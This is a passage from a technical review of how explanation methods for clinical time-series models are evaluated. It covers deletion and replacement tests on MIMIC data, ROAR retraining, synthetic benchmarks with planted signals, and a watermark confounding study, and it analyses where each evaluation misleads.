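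Impossible records can also inflate the result of a deletion test. The earlier model $X_1 + 5(X_1 - X_2)^2$ predicts 2 for a patient with both inputs at 2. If the analyst sets $X_2$ to its mean of 0, the prediction rises to 22. Judged by absolute change in the prediction, a method that ranks $X_2$ first would seem to have found the most important input, even though the squared term is zero for every real patient.

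### The MIMIC-III mortality test

Many later comparisons build on a test that Tonekaboni and colleagues designed for FIT. Their model was a recurrent network that predicted death within the next 48 hours from age, gender, ethnicity, eight vital signs and 20 laboratory values. They removed either the observations in the top 5% of a method's importance scores or the 50 most important observations for each patient, then measured how far the model's AUC fell.

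| Method | Fall in AUC, top 5% | Fall in AUC, top 50 per patient |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.046 | 0.133 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| GradSHAP | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.087 |
| Occlusion with random numbers | 0.028 | 0.095 |
| Occlusion with values from the data | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| RETAIN | 0.020 | 0.032 |

Like integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and GradSHAP use the network's internal calculations to trace a prediction back to its inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions for altered copies of one record. FIT had the largest falls in both versions of the test, but in the first it led DeepLIFT by only 0.001, well within the reported variation. The order of the other methods depended on the version. Integrated gradients beat both forms of occlusion when the test removed the top 5%, but lost to both when it removed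 the top 50.

The versions differ in which patients they include as well as in the number of cells removed. With 31 features and 48 hours, a record has 1,488 cells, so 50 cells are about 3% of it. The second version therefore removed no more cells per patient than the first did on average, yet it produced a fall almost three times as large for FIT. This is probably because Tonekaboni and colleagues restricted the second version to patients whose predicted risk changed by more than 0.85 during the stay, to ensure that the removed observations had high scores. But FIT scores changes in risk, and these patients also have the largest changes for it to score.

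On a second task, predicting treatments such as ventilation, LIME had the largest fall in the first version, at 0.028 against 0.024 for FIT. GradSHAP had the largest in the second, at 0.072, and every method except occlusion with values from the data had a larger fall than FIT's 0.050.

The replacement rule also suits FIT. Because neighbouring hours are correlated, Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced a removed observation with the previous measurement instead of just blanking it out. According to Leung and colleagues, the test carried that measurement forward through all later hours as well. Suppose a patient's lactate rises from 2 to 6 mmol/L in hour 10 and stays there. If a method flags hour 10, the test sets lactate to 2 from then on, which removes the whole rise. If it flags only hour 11, the test carries forward the 6 from hour 10 and nothing changes. A method therefore gains from flagging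 the moment of change, as FIT is designed to do, but not from flagging the hours in which lactate remained high.

In their test of Dynamask, Crabbé and van der Schaar used the same data and preprocessing but replaced each selected observation with that variable's average over the patient's 48 hours. They compared the new predictions with the original ones instead of using the AUC, which depends on who died. They measured cross-entropy, which grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart, and the share of patients whose predicted class stayed the same. Over a range of proportions replaced, the observations that Dynamask selected had the largest effect on both measures.

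Replacing a value with its average over the whole stay is close to Dynamask's blurring with a very wide window. Dynamask also had the advantage of fitting a separate mask for each share of values tested, while methods such as integrated gradients use a single ranking for all shares. Like the blurring, the test cannot detect the importance of a laboratory value that stays constant throughout the stay. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that most patients kept their predicted class after the replacement, so the test compares methods mainly on shifts too small to change a decision.

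Leung and colleagues examined the masking rules themselves when they tested WinIT. They objected that carrying a value forward to the end of the record masks very different numbers of cells. Flagging heart rate in hour 5 of 48 masks 44 cells, while flagging it in hour 45 masks four. A method that tends to flag early hours therefore has an advantage. They compared three rules:

- END masks the flagged observation and all later ones of the same variable.
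- STD masks from the flagged observation until the variable has moved more than a chosen number of standard deviations away from it.
- STD-BAL works down the ranking with the STD rule until it has masked a fixed number of cells.

Suppose the heart rate is 90 in hour 9 and then 120, 118, 121 and 95 in hours 10 to 13, and the limit is one standard deviation, which is 15. If hour 10 is flagged, STD masks hours 10 to 12 and stops at hour 13, because 95 is 25 below 120. END masks all 39 hours from hour 10 to hour 48.

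Fixing the number of masked cells also biases the test. Leung and colleagues point out that it hides less of the information that is spread over many hours. They found that the choice of masking rule can lead to very different conclusions about which method is best, and they recommend reporting results for several rules. All three rules mask only one variable at a time, so its near-duplicates remain in the record.

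### The PyHealth benchmark

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that covers more tasks and models but describes the removal step less fully. Fan, Wu and colleagues tested six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV using PyHealth, an open-source library for clinical prediction. The tasks were to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each task, they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a transformer, and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer, giving nine pairs of model and task.

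The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results. The mortality dataset has 137,778 patients, more than the number of intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, so it must include patients from other wards. Kernel SHAP and LIME are slow, so Fan and colleagues explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples. They estimate that explaining every mortality prediction would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME.

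They combined the two deletion measures into one score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), and counted how often each method had the higher score. The table below shows each method's total wins over the other five, as well as its wins over integrated gradients and over a random ranking.

| Method | Wins over the other five methods | Wins over integrated gradients | Wins over a random ranking |
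|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 25 of 30 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 34 of 42 | – | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 22 of 42 | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 14 of 42 | 1 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 14 of 42 | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 11 of 42 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Chefer's method weights a network's attention by its gradients, so it works only for the two models with attention layers, which leaves six pairs. GIM is a gradient method for large language models. Fan and colleagues conclude that Chefer's method and integrated gradients are the most faithful, and that DeepLIFT, GIM and LIME are unreliable because each scored worse than a random ranking at least twice. Chefer's method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

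Integrated gradients beat LIME and the random ranking in every pair, which is fairly strong evidence within this test. The evidence that Chefer's method beats integrated gradients is much weaker. It won four of the six pairs, and a fair coin would come up heads at least four times in six tosses about a third of the time. The pairs are also not fully independent, because they share datasets and use similar models, and the table counts a narrow win the same as a wide one.

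Fan and colleagues do not state what replaces a removed code or laboratory value, and they do not discuss correlation between inputs. Other researchers can look up the replacement rule in the public code, but they cannot tell from the paper alone what the test measures. Integrated gradients, for example, measures the change from a reference record to the patient's own, so it has an advantage if the test fills removed inputs with values from that same reference, but not if the test deletes them altogether.

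When an analyst disturbs one part of a transformer, other parts can compensate, an effect called self-repair. Attention weights add up to 1, so reducing the weight on one input increases the weight on others. If one of those others is a near-duplicate of the first input, the prediction may hardly change, even without retraining.

### The same methods under three rules

Yeo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much the replacement rule matters, because they ran the same comparison under three different rules. They were testing their own method, the temporal island sparse autoencoder (TI-SAE), which learns a dictionary of 1,280 patterns from a trained model's internal state. Each pattern involves a few variables and up to four stretches of time, and a separate selector picks the stretches that matter most for a patient's prediction.

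The comparison covered three tasks on both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, with five models for each. The discrete model is a transformer that sorts every reading into a bin, such as a range of heart rates. STraTS is a transformer that uses the raw value and its time. The models take individual readings instead of a table with every gap filled, so the first removal rule can delete a reading without replacing it. The second rule replaces the reading with the variable's median in the training data, and the third replaces it with the patient's own value of the same variable at the nearest time.

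Each AOPC below is an average over the three tasks and two databases. If the predictions are probabilities, a value of 0.191 means that removing the top-ranked readings changed them by about 19 percentage points on average.

| Model | Method | Reading deleted | Training median | Nearest value in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Attention | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Discrete | Integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
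| STraTS | Dynamask | 0.252 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| STraTS | Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.067 |

On the discrete model, attention does far better than integrated gradients when the test deletes readings, but worse when it replaces them. On STraTS, Dynamask's score is more than twice that of integrated gradients under deletion and about half under replacement. The ranking of methods depends on whether the test deletes or replaces readings, even though the patients, tasks and models stay the same.

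The reversals also affect the paper's main result. Yeo and colleagues report that TI-SAE has the highest AOPC on four of the five models under the nearest-value rule, which they consider the most realistic. They also published results under the other two rules, and the table below gives the method with the highest AOPC in each case. TSR is a gradient method that scores hours and variables separately, then combines the scores. HyMaTE and BAT are further networks for clinical records.

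| Model | Reading deleted | Training median | Nearest value in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | TI-SAE, 0.197 | Integrated gradients, 0.100 | TI-SAE, 0.086 |
| Discrete, pretrained | TI-SAE, 0.071 | Integrated gradients, 0.086 | TI-SAE, 0.076 |
| HyMaTE | Attention, 0.143 | TI-SAE, 0.099 | TI-SAE, 0.097 |
| BAT | TSR, 0.100 | TSR, 0.071 | TI-SAE, 0.043 |
| STraTS | Dynamask, 0.252 | Integrated gradients, 0.106 | TSR, 0.071 |

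No method scores best under all three rules on any model. TI-SAE scores best on four models under the nearest-value rule, on two under deletion and on one under the median rule, where it leads integrated gradients and TSR by only 0.001. On STraTS, TI-SAE (0.015) and attention (0.019) score below a random ranking (0.025) under the median rule, but above it under the other two.

### What the reversals mean

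The reversal between attention and integrated gradients is the clearer of the two because both rankings stayed fixed and only the replacement rule changed. Attention weights do not depend on that rule, and Yeo and colleagues computed integrated gradients from a median reference.

A likely explanation is that deleting a reading also removes the evidence that a doctor ordered the test, whereas replacing the reading with the median keeps that evidence. Attention may highlight readings whose presence matters, while integrated gradients with a median reference highlights values far from typical.

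The other models fit this explanation. In all four models with attention weights, attention's AOPC fell by roughly half when the test replaced readings with the median instead of deleting them. The AOPC of integrated gradients rose in three of these models and fell by only 11% in the fourth. A matching rule would also produce the integrated gradients result, since that method uses the median as its reference. The explanation remains a hypothesis because nobody has tested whether high-attention readings matter because they are present.

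The result for Dynamask is harder to interpret because Yeo and colleagues fitted its masks under each replacement rule, so the attribution changed along with the test. They also matched TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for time series, to each rule. Matching the rule did not guarantee a good result. Under deletion, Dynamask led on STraTS but scored only 0.070 on the discrete model, and TimeSHAP was near the bottom on every model.

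Dynamask's figures for STraTS are also inconsistent. The summary gives an average of 0.034 under the nearest-value rule, but the detailed results for mortality and length of stay are 0.033, 0.204, 0.048 and 0.051. With these four values, the average over all six combinations would be at least 0.056 unless the two readmission results were negative. Dynamask might then score almost the same as integrated gradients instead of half as much. The reversal under the median rule does not depend on this figure.

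The averages also combine results that disagree. On the discrete model with nearest values, integrated gradients beats attention in four of the six combinations of task and database and loses in the other two. For mortality in MIMIC-III, attention leads 0.100 to 0.086. Yeo and colleagues then applied the same trained model to MIMIC-IV patients admitted from 2014 onwards, none of whom were in MIMIC-III. Attention scored about the same, at 0.097, but integrated gradients fell to 0.045. The gap between the two methods therefore depends on the patients as well as the rule.

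### What the nearest-value rule misses

The nearest-value rule, which Yeo and colleagues describe as an approximation to conditional replacement, conditions on only one variable. The substituted value can therefore still contradict the patient's other readings, as it does at the onset of shock.

The rule also removes little information, because neighbouring readings are similar. If the discrete model sorts both into the same bin, the replacement changes nothing. For example, if a patient's lactate is 6.0, 6.2 and 5.9 mmol/L in successive tests, swapping each value for its neighbour leaves the lactate high throughout. The rule can therefore show the importance of a sudden change much better than that of a level that stays abnormal. It also can't replace the result of a test performed only once, because there is no neighbouring value to use.

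Smaller changes to the record lead to smaller changes in the prediction. On the discrete model, every method has a lower AOPC with the nearest value than with the median, and attention and integrated gradients both fall by about 40%. A lower score in one column than in another therefore does not show that a method became less accurate. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, and even there the random ranking is a useful reference. On the discrete model, its AOPC is 0.022 with the median, 0.006 with deletion and 0.002 with the nearest value. Part of every score under the median rule comes from making the whole record look more normal, whichever readings the method selects. Subtracting the random score does not undo the reversals.

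Correlation over time may also explain why comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree in these data. For mortality in MIMIC-III with the discrete model, replacing the top 10% of readings according to integrated gradients changes the prediction by 0.057, while replacing a random 10% has no measurable effect, so integrated gradients looks much better than chance by comprehensiveness. But keeping only its top 10% changes the prediction by 0.164, compared with 0.056 for a random 10%, so it looks much worse than chance by sufficiency. A random tenth of the readings may represent the record better than the top tenth because it is spread over the whole record and each reading resembles its neighbours.

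### The choice of shares and the sign of the effect

The average over shares can also hide a crossing of two curves. Cluster-TCAV groups a model's internal representations into 50 clusters and gives every reading in a cluster the same score. For mortality in MIMIC-IV with the discrete model, TI-SAE and Cluster-TCAV have almost the same AOPC, 0.102 and 0.099, but their comprehensiveness is very different:

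| Share of readings replaced | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.107 |
| Cluster-TCAV | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.106 | 0.163 | 0.208 |

A doctor who will look at only a few readings would prefer TI-SAE. It would be far ahead in a test that stopped at 20%, while Cluster-TCAV would be far ahead in a test that used only 50%. The published AOPC values differ slightly from the plain averages of these five shares, so the calculation probably included other shares.

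TI-SAE's comprehensiveness falls slightly after 20%, which shows that effects can cancel. Some readings raise a patient's predicted risk and others lower it, so replacing both kinds can bring the prediction back towards where it started. Yeo and colleagues ranked readings under integrated gradients by the absolute size of their effect, so the top of that list can include evidence for and against the predicted outcome. But they trained TI-SAE's selector to find patterns that support that outcome. If the test counts movement away from the predicted outcome, as is usual, this difference puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage, however well it measures the size of an effect.

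The selector's training also resembles the test because its loss rewards sufficiency and comprehensiveness, applied to the model's internal patterns instead of to the readings. One part of the loss rewards selections that preserve the prediction when the model keeps only the selected patterns, and the other rewards selections whose removal weakens the prediction. But the objective alone does not explain TI-SAE's results. When Yeo and colleagues trained a selector with the same objective on the model's internal state without the dictionary, its AOPC with nearest values was only 0.038.

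### How well the comparison represents each method

The standard generators for FIT and WinIT assume a complete, regular grid. Yeo and colleagues tried several adaptations for irregular readings and reported the one that worked best, which deletes readings and uses no generator. With nearest values, the adapted FIT scores 0.011 to 0.022 across the five models, and the adapted WinIT scores 0.020 to 0.032. These low scores on irregular records don't show that the original methods would do poorly on the hourly grids they were designed for. Yeo and colleagues left out three other methods, including ExtremalMask, which did no better than chance after adaptation.

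In other respects, they made choices that favored the competing methods. For integrated gradients, they tried both an all-zero reference and the median and kept the one with better deletion results. For models that take raw values, they tried two versions of each method and reported the higher score. Still, the developers of a new method usually know how to get good results from it, and may not know the competing methods as well. An independent group would have to repeat the comparison to show how much this matters.

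The reported standard deviations are at most 0.006, but they reflect only which patients were sampled and leave out the effect of retraining the model. When Yeo and colleagues retrained TI-SAE's selector with five random seeds, keeping the underlying model fixed, the AOPC for mortality in MIMIC-III was 0.151 with a standard deviation of 0.008. The variation may be larger if the underlying model is retrained too. Attention's lead of 0.079 under deletion on the discrete model is much larger than 0.008, but integrated gradients' lead of 0.007 with nearest values is slightly smaller.

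They also ran a deletion test on the learned patterns. Setting the 26 highest-ranked patterns to zero changed the prediction by 0.170, compared with 0.099 for 26 patterns chosen at random from the selected set. Near-duplicates are less of a problem here, because only 1.4% of pattern pairs had activations with a correlation above 0.5 across patients. But zero is still a constant replacement value, and the result cannot be compared with results from methods that score individual readings.

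Some results hold under all three rules. The two gradient methods, integrated gradients and TSR, both have a higher AOPC than TimeSHAP and the adapted versions of FIT and WinIT in all 15 combinations of model and rule, and their own scores are always close. This agrees with the PyHealth benchmark, where integrated gradients beat Kernel SHAP in seven of nine pairs. However, the two studies use data from the same hospital, and none of the rules removes near-duplicate variables together, so a shared weakness could have produced the same result in both.

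## Retraining after removal, and tests with a known answer

A deletion test on a fixed model runs that model on altered records, many of which describe impossible patients. Researchers can work around this by retraining the model on the altered records, so that the test records resemble its training data. They can also build artificial data in which they choose which inputs matter, then check each attribution against that choice.

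### How ROAR works

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. She is not the Hooker who tested extrapolation in forests and neural networks. The test has five steps:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every case in the training and test sets.
2. In each case, replace the highest-scoring inputs, for example the top 10%, with an uninformative value such as the mean.
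3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat with larger shares and plot the accuracy against the share removed.

The attribution method whose curve falls fastest is ranked best. Because the retrained model has learned from altered records, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than errors caused by unfamiliar inputs. For example, setting $X_2$ to 0 raised the squared error of the earlier model $X_1 + 5(X_1 - X_2)^2$, whose two inputs are identical, by 75. A model retrained with $X_2$ at 0 would use $X_1$ alone and make no errors.

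ROAR's drawback is that it measures the accuracy of retrained models, while the attribution describes the original one. If a method ranks the same input first in every case, removing that input and retraining gives its LOCO score. If that input has a near-duplicate, accuracy hardly falls, so the input seems unimportant.

### An unused input that outranks a used one

Suppose a risk score depends on the pressure from an arterial line, $X_1$, and half as strongly on lactate, $Z$:

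$$Y = X_1 + 0.5Z$$

The record also contains a cuff pressure, $X_2$, which has a correlation of 0.95 with $X_1$, but the model does not use it. Lactate is independent of both pressures, all three inputs have a variance of 1, and the model has learned the formula exactly. Two attribution methods rank $X_1$ first but put different inputs second.

If ROAR removes both pressures, the new model has only lactate and cannot recover $X_1$, so the squared error is 1.0. If it removes $X_1$ and lactate, the new model predicts $0.95X_2$. The squared error is then $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$ from the arterial pressure plus 0.25 from lactate, or 0.3475 in total. ROAR therefore gives a better score to the method that ranks the unused cuff pressure above lactate.

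Replacing values with the mean and keeping the original model gives the opposite result. With the two pressures replaced, the model still predicts $0.5Z$ and has an error of 1.0. With $X_1$ and lactate replaced, it predicts 0 for everyone and has an error of 1.25.

If lactate has a weight of $b$ and the pressures have a correlation of $r$, the two errors under ROAR are 1 and $1 - r^2 + b^2$. ROAR scores a ranking higher for placing the unused input above lactate whenever $r$ is larger than $b$. At a correlation of 0.95, lactate would need almost the same weight as the arterial pressure to come second under ROAR.

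Averaging over the first two removals, as a curve does, makes the problem worse:

| Ranking | ROAR: one removed | ROAR: two removed | ROAR: average | Mean replacement: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, $Z$, $X_2$ | 0.0975 | 0.3475 | 0.22 | 1.125 |
| $X_1$, $X_2$, $Z$ | 0.0975 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| $X_2$, $X_1$, $Z$ | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| $Z$, $X_1$, $X_2$ | 0.25 | 0.3475 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

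The ranking in the first row matches the model's weights. Of the four rankings, it has the highest average under mean replacement and the lowest under ROAR. Its ROAR average is less than half that of a ranking that puts cuff pressure first, even though the model doesn't use cuff pressure.

The ranking that does better under ROAR makes sense if the question is about the data. The cuff pressure does predict the outcome, and erasing the information about blood pressure requires removing both readings. Shapley values averaged over retrained models give the same ranking, with 0.55 for $X_1$, 0.45 for $X_2$ and 0.25 for $Z$. A good result under ROAR is therefore weak evidence that an attribution shows what a particular network uses.

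### Information in the pattern of gaps

ROAR usually removes different inputs from different patients, and the new model can detect which ones are missing. In 2022, Rong, Leemann and colleagues showed for image classifiers that the pattern of removed inputs can itself leak information about the outcome. They designed an alternative test, ROAD (remove and debias), to reduce this leak.

The same thing could happen with patient records. Suppose a method ranks lactate first for every patient whom the model expects to die, and temperature first for everyone else. ROAR sets lactate to its mean in the first group and temperature to its mean in the second. The retrained model can reproduce the old predictions by checking which column contains the mean. Accuracy does not fall, so the method looks worthless, even if it picked the most influential input for each patient.

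This leak affects only methods whose choice of inputs varies with the outcome. Removing the same inputs from every patient doesn't leak information about the outcome, and neither does removing inputs at random. A method can therefore score worse than random under ROAR even if the inputs it chose are relevant.

### ROAR on MIMIC-IV

Meng and colleagues used ROAR to compare explanation methods on the 43,005 MIMIC-IV stays described earlier, predicting in-hospital mortality from the first 24 hours. They trained on 60% of the stays, used 20% for validation and tested on the other 20%. Four of their five networks took the full grid of 24 hours by 164 features as input: an LSTM, a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a transformer and IMV-LSTM, which has built-in attention weights for variables and hours. The fifth, AutoInt, took the table of 409 summary columns. The networks' AUCs ranged from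 0.901 for AutoInt to 0.955 for IMV-LSTM.

The comparison included six gradient-based methods, five methods that alter inputs, IMV-LSTM's attention weights and a random ranking. The gradient-based methods do not work on AutoInt, because it converts categories into learned codes. Meng and colleagues removed each patient's cells in steps of 10%, up to 100%, by replacing each cell with its mean in the training set. At each step, they retrained the network and measured its performance on the altered test set. With 55 combinations of network and ranking, this comes to about 550 rounds of training.

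They summarised each curve by its area, which is roughly the average performance over all steps. The areas below are for the AUC, and a lower area means a better ranking:

| Method | AutoInt | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 0.696 | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.805 |
| Feature ablation | 0.733 | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy inputs | – | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.899 | 0.851 |
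| Integrated gradients | – | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
| Attention weights | – | – | – | – | 0.892 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Permutation | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Occlusion | 0.866 | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.917 | 0.920 |
| Random ranking | 0.842 | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.915 |

ArchDetect had the lowest area for every network, and feature ablation had the second lowest. The same was true when Meng and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to finding the minority of patients who die. They conclude that ArchDetect gives the most reasonable ranking. Its lead over feature ablation is only 0.006 for the TCN and 0.008 for the transformer, and they don't report how much the areas vary between training runs.

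Their procedure has no step for correlated features. It scores, ranks and replaces each of the 3,936 cells separately, so the retrained model can use systolic pressure in place of mean pressure, INR in place of prothrombin time, or one copy of a carried-forward laboratory result in place of another. A method benefits from ranking duplicates next to each other, because accuracy falls only once the last copy has been replaced.

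The random ranking shows how redundant the data are. The LSTM had an AUC of 0.938 on the complete data, and its area under random removal was 0.909. The AUC is 0.5 at the last step, where no information is left, so the average over the steps from 10% to 90% must have been about 0.93. The network could apparently predict almost as well with most of the input cells removed, probably because neighbouring hours and repeated values made up for the missing ones. Random removal reduced performance more for AutoInt, which has at most a few summaries of each variable.

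ArchDetect's lead may be partly due to how it calculates scores. It starts from a record in which every input is zero, restores one input, divides the resulting change in the prediction by the input's value and squares the result. In a linear model this gives the squared weight, which is the same for every patient. ROAR would then remove the same cells from everyone, so the retrained model could not learn about them from other patients or from the pattern of gaps. Integrated gradients multiplies the weight by how far the patient's value is from a reference value, so ROAR would remove a cell from some patients and leave it in others.

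This can only be part of the explanation. Plain gradients are also the same for every patient in a linear model, yet their area for the LSTM was 0.898, far worse than ArchDetect's. Feature ablation, which does depend on the patient's own values, came second. It would help to know how often each method removes the same cell from different patients.

Occlusion does no better than a random ranking, which is also puzzling because feature ablation does so well. Both methods replace inputs with a baseline value and record the change in the prediction, but occlusion replaces a contiguous block while feature ablation replaces a single input. Their results might differ more because of settings, such as the baseline value, than because of this difference between the methods.

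The training mean also stands for a missing test in these data, so replacing all 24 lactate cells with it makes a tested patient look untested. Replacing only some of them puts the mean in the middle of a run of identical values, which makes the gaps easy to detect.

As a further check on ArchDetect, Meng and colleagues compared its 50 most important features across networks. Any two networks shared at least 40 of the 50, and any two of the four that read the full grid shared at least 44. They consider such agreement necessary for a correct method, on the grounds that the true set of important features is unique. But when two features are near-duplicates, equally accurate networks can rely on different ones, so the set need not be unique. The transformer's top 50, for example, included INR but not prothrombin time, while IMV-LSTM's included both.

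### Planted signals in synthetic time series

With artificial data, a researcher can compare an attribution directly with the inputs that determine the outcome. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 such datasets by combining ten layouts with seven kinds of background series. Each case has 50 variables and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. In most datasets, they added 1 to the informative cells of one class and subtracted 1 from those of the other. The informative cells might form a block in the middle or a block that moves from case to case, or they might cover a few variables or a few time steps. They make up more than 35% of cells in the easiest layouts and less than 5% in the hardest.

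Ismail and colleagues applied ten explanation methods to LSTMs, TCNs and transformers that classified more than 95% of cases correctly. They masked the top-ranked cells and measured the fall in accuracy. Because they had generated the data, they could draw the replacements from the known background distribution. This keeps the masked inputs similar to the training data, so the models don't need retraining. The method works when the background is independent noise. In a series where each value depends on the previous one, the replacement would also have to be consistent with the values around it.

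They also calculated importance-weighted precision and recall. Precision is the share of the total importance in the selected cells that belongs to informative cells. Recall is the share of the total importance in the informative cells that is in the selected cells.

Many combinations of network and explanation method did little better than a random ranking, and the type of network affected precision and recall more than the explanation method did. The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted almost every variable in them. When Ismail and colleagues presented the same data as an image to a convolutional network, the attributions were much more accurate. They conclude that the methods do not separate importance over time from importance across variables, but they do not give a mathematical reason.

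A steep fall in accuracy did not indicate a correct attribution either. In most cases, the methods with the steepest curves had the lowest precision and recall. The table shows the results for a TCN and a block of informative cells in the middle. The paper that reports these results also proposed TSR, the method that scores time steps and variables separately.

| Method | Area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) | Area under the accuracy curve after masking (lower is better) |
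|---|---|---|
| TSR with gradients | 0.399 | 62.2 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.3 |
| Gradients | 0.331 | 64.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.0 |

TSR ranks first on both measures, but the order of the other three methods is reversed between them. Anyone using the deletion test to choose among those three would therefore have picked SmoothGrad, the least accurate.

The uninformative cells are mostly uncorrelated with the informative ones. Ismail and colleagues sampled every variable independently, so no variable nearly duplicates an informative one. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a method can distinguish closely correlated variables, such as systolic and mean blood pressure.

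The informative cells do overlap, because they all carry the same signal. When the background is independent noise with variance 1, any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. A network that averaged only three informative cells would classify 96% of cases correctly, enough to pass the 95% threshold, although the larger blocks contain more than 875 of them. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need all the informative cells. An attribution that highlights only the few cells a network uses would be correct about the network but have low recall.

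In the autoregressive datasets, decoys in the same variable can also be useful to the network. Each value is 0.9 times the previous value plus new noise. The cell just before an informative block carries no signal, but it shares most of its noise with the first cell inside. A classifier that used only the first informative cell would be right 67% of the time. Also subtracting 0.9 times the preceding cell would raise its accuracy to 84%, which makes that outside cell a suppressor variable. An attribution that highlights the outside cell loses precision even if the network relies on it.

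### FIT's simulated data

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on three smaller simulations before turning to MIMIC-III. In the Spike data, each case has three independent series of 80 time steps with random spikes. The outcome changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular series and stays at 1. Only that series at the time of that spike counts as important. The network they explained had an AUC of 0.99, so it had almost certainly learned the rule.

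| Method | AUC for finding the planted cell | Area under the precision-recall curve | Fall in the network's AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.968 | 0.866 | 0.323 |
| Occlusion with random numbers | 0.943 | 0.894 | 0.231 |
| Occlusion with values from the data | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.344 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.941 | 0.520 | 0.356 |
| GradSHAP | 0.933 | 0.516 | 0.295 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.671 | 0.375 |
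| LIME | 0.926 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

FIT has the highest AUC, but both forms of occlusion do better on the precision-recall measure, which is more informative when important cells are rare. LIME, for example, has a high AUC of 0.926 even though, with 240 cells per case, it ranks about 18 irrelevant cells above the planted one. The deletion test again conflicts with the known answer, since integrated gradients causes the largest fall in the network's AUC but finds the planted cell less precisely than FIT or either form of occlusion. However, the variation in that fall is large, at 0.146 for integrated gradients.

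The other two simulations switch between hidden states. In the State data, the outcome depends on one feature in the first state and on another in the second. The Switch-Feature data have three states and smoother series. FIT had the highest AUC in both, with 0.798 on State, compared with 0.565 for the next-best method, and 0.720 on Switch-Feature, compared with 0.590.

FIT's lead depends on what Tonekaboni and colleagues counted as the correct answer. The outcome at every time step depends on the current value of the relevant feature, but they marked the feature as important only when the state changes. If a state lasts ten hours, a method that highlights the feature throughout is marked wrong for nine of them. They report that gradient and attention methods highlighted the feature in this way. FIT scores changes in the prediction, so the correct answer they chose matches FIT's own definition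 of importance.

Decoys are independent of the planted series in the Spike data but not in the State data. The covariances in the State data give no two features a correlation above about 0.01 within a state. But when the state changes, the averages of the two relevant features both shift by 2, while their variance within a state is only 0.8. If the two states are equally common, these features have an overall correlation of about 0.56. In the Switch-Feature data, similar shifts give the first and third features a correlation of about −0.5.

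These correlations make the planted answer less certain. Which feature matters depends on the current state, and a network can use both features to infer that state. A sudden jump in the second feature can therefore affect the prediction even when the outcome depends only on the first. Scoring against the planted answer counts that effect as an error.

A better test for intensive care would combine real records with an invented outcome. For example, a researcher could keep the real blood pressures, generate the outcome from mean pressure alone, and set the model's weights by hand so that they are known. The model would not use systolic pressure, even though it is strongly correlated with mean pressure. None of the simulations above includes such a near-duplicate.

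### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues varied how informative an input was during training and checked whether attributions changed accordingly. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each, under three conditions. In the confounded condition, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced condition, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third condition had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks per condition, using five splits of the data and five random initialisations.

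The networks in the confounded condition used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The AUC of the networks in the balanced condition stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 on every test set.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and GradSHAP, to test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. If attributions show what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher in the confounded condition than in the other two.

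The ratio was high for watermarked pictures in all three conditions, even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, and whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter that uses no trained network. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to conspicuous structures in the picture.

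A high score for an uninformative watermark can correctly describe the network. When watermarks were added to the test pictures, the AUC of the networks trained without them fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.85, so the watermarks affected their predictions. The balanced condition is stronger evidence that such scores can be wrong, because those networks were about equally accurate with and without watermarks. Even there, a network might use the watermarked background to subtract the watermark from the animal, as with a suppressor variable.

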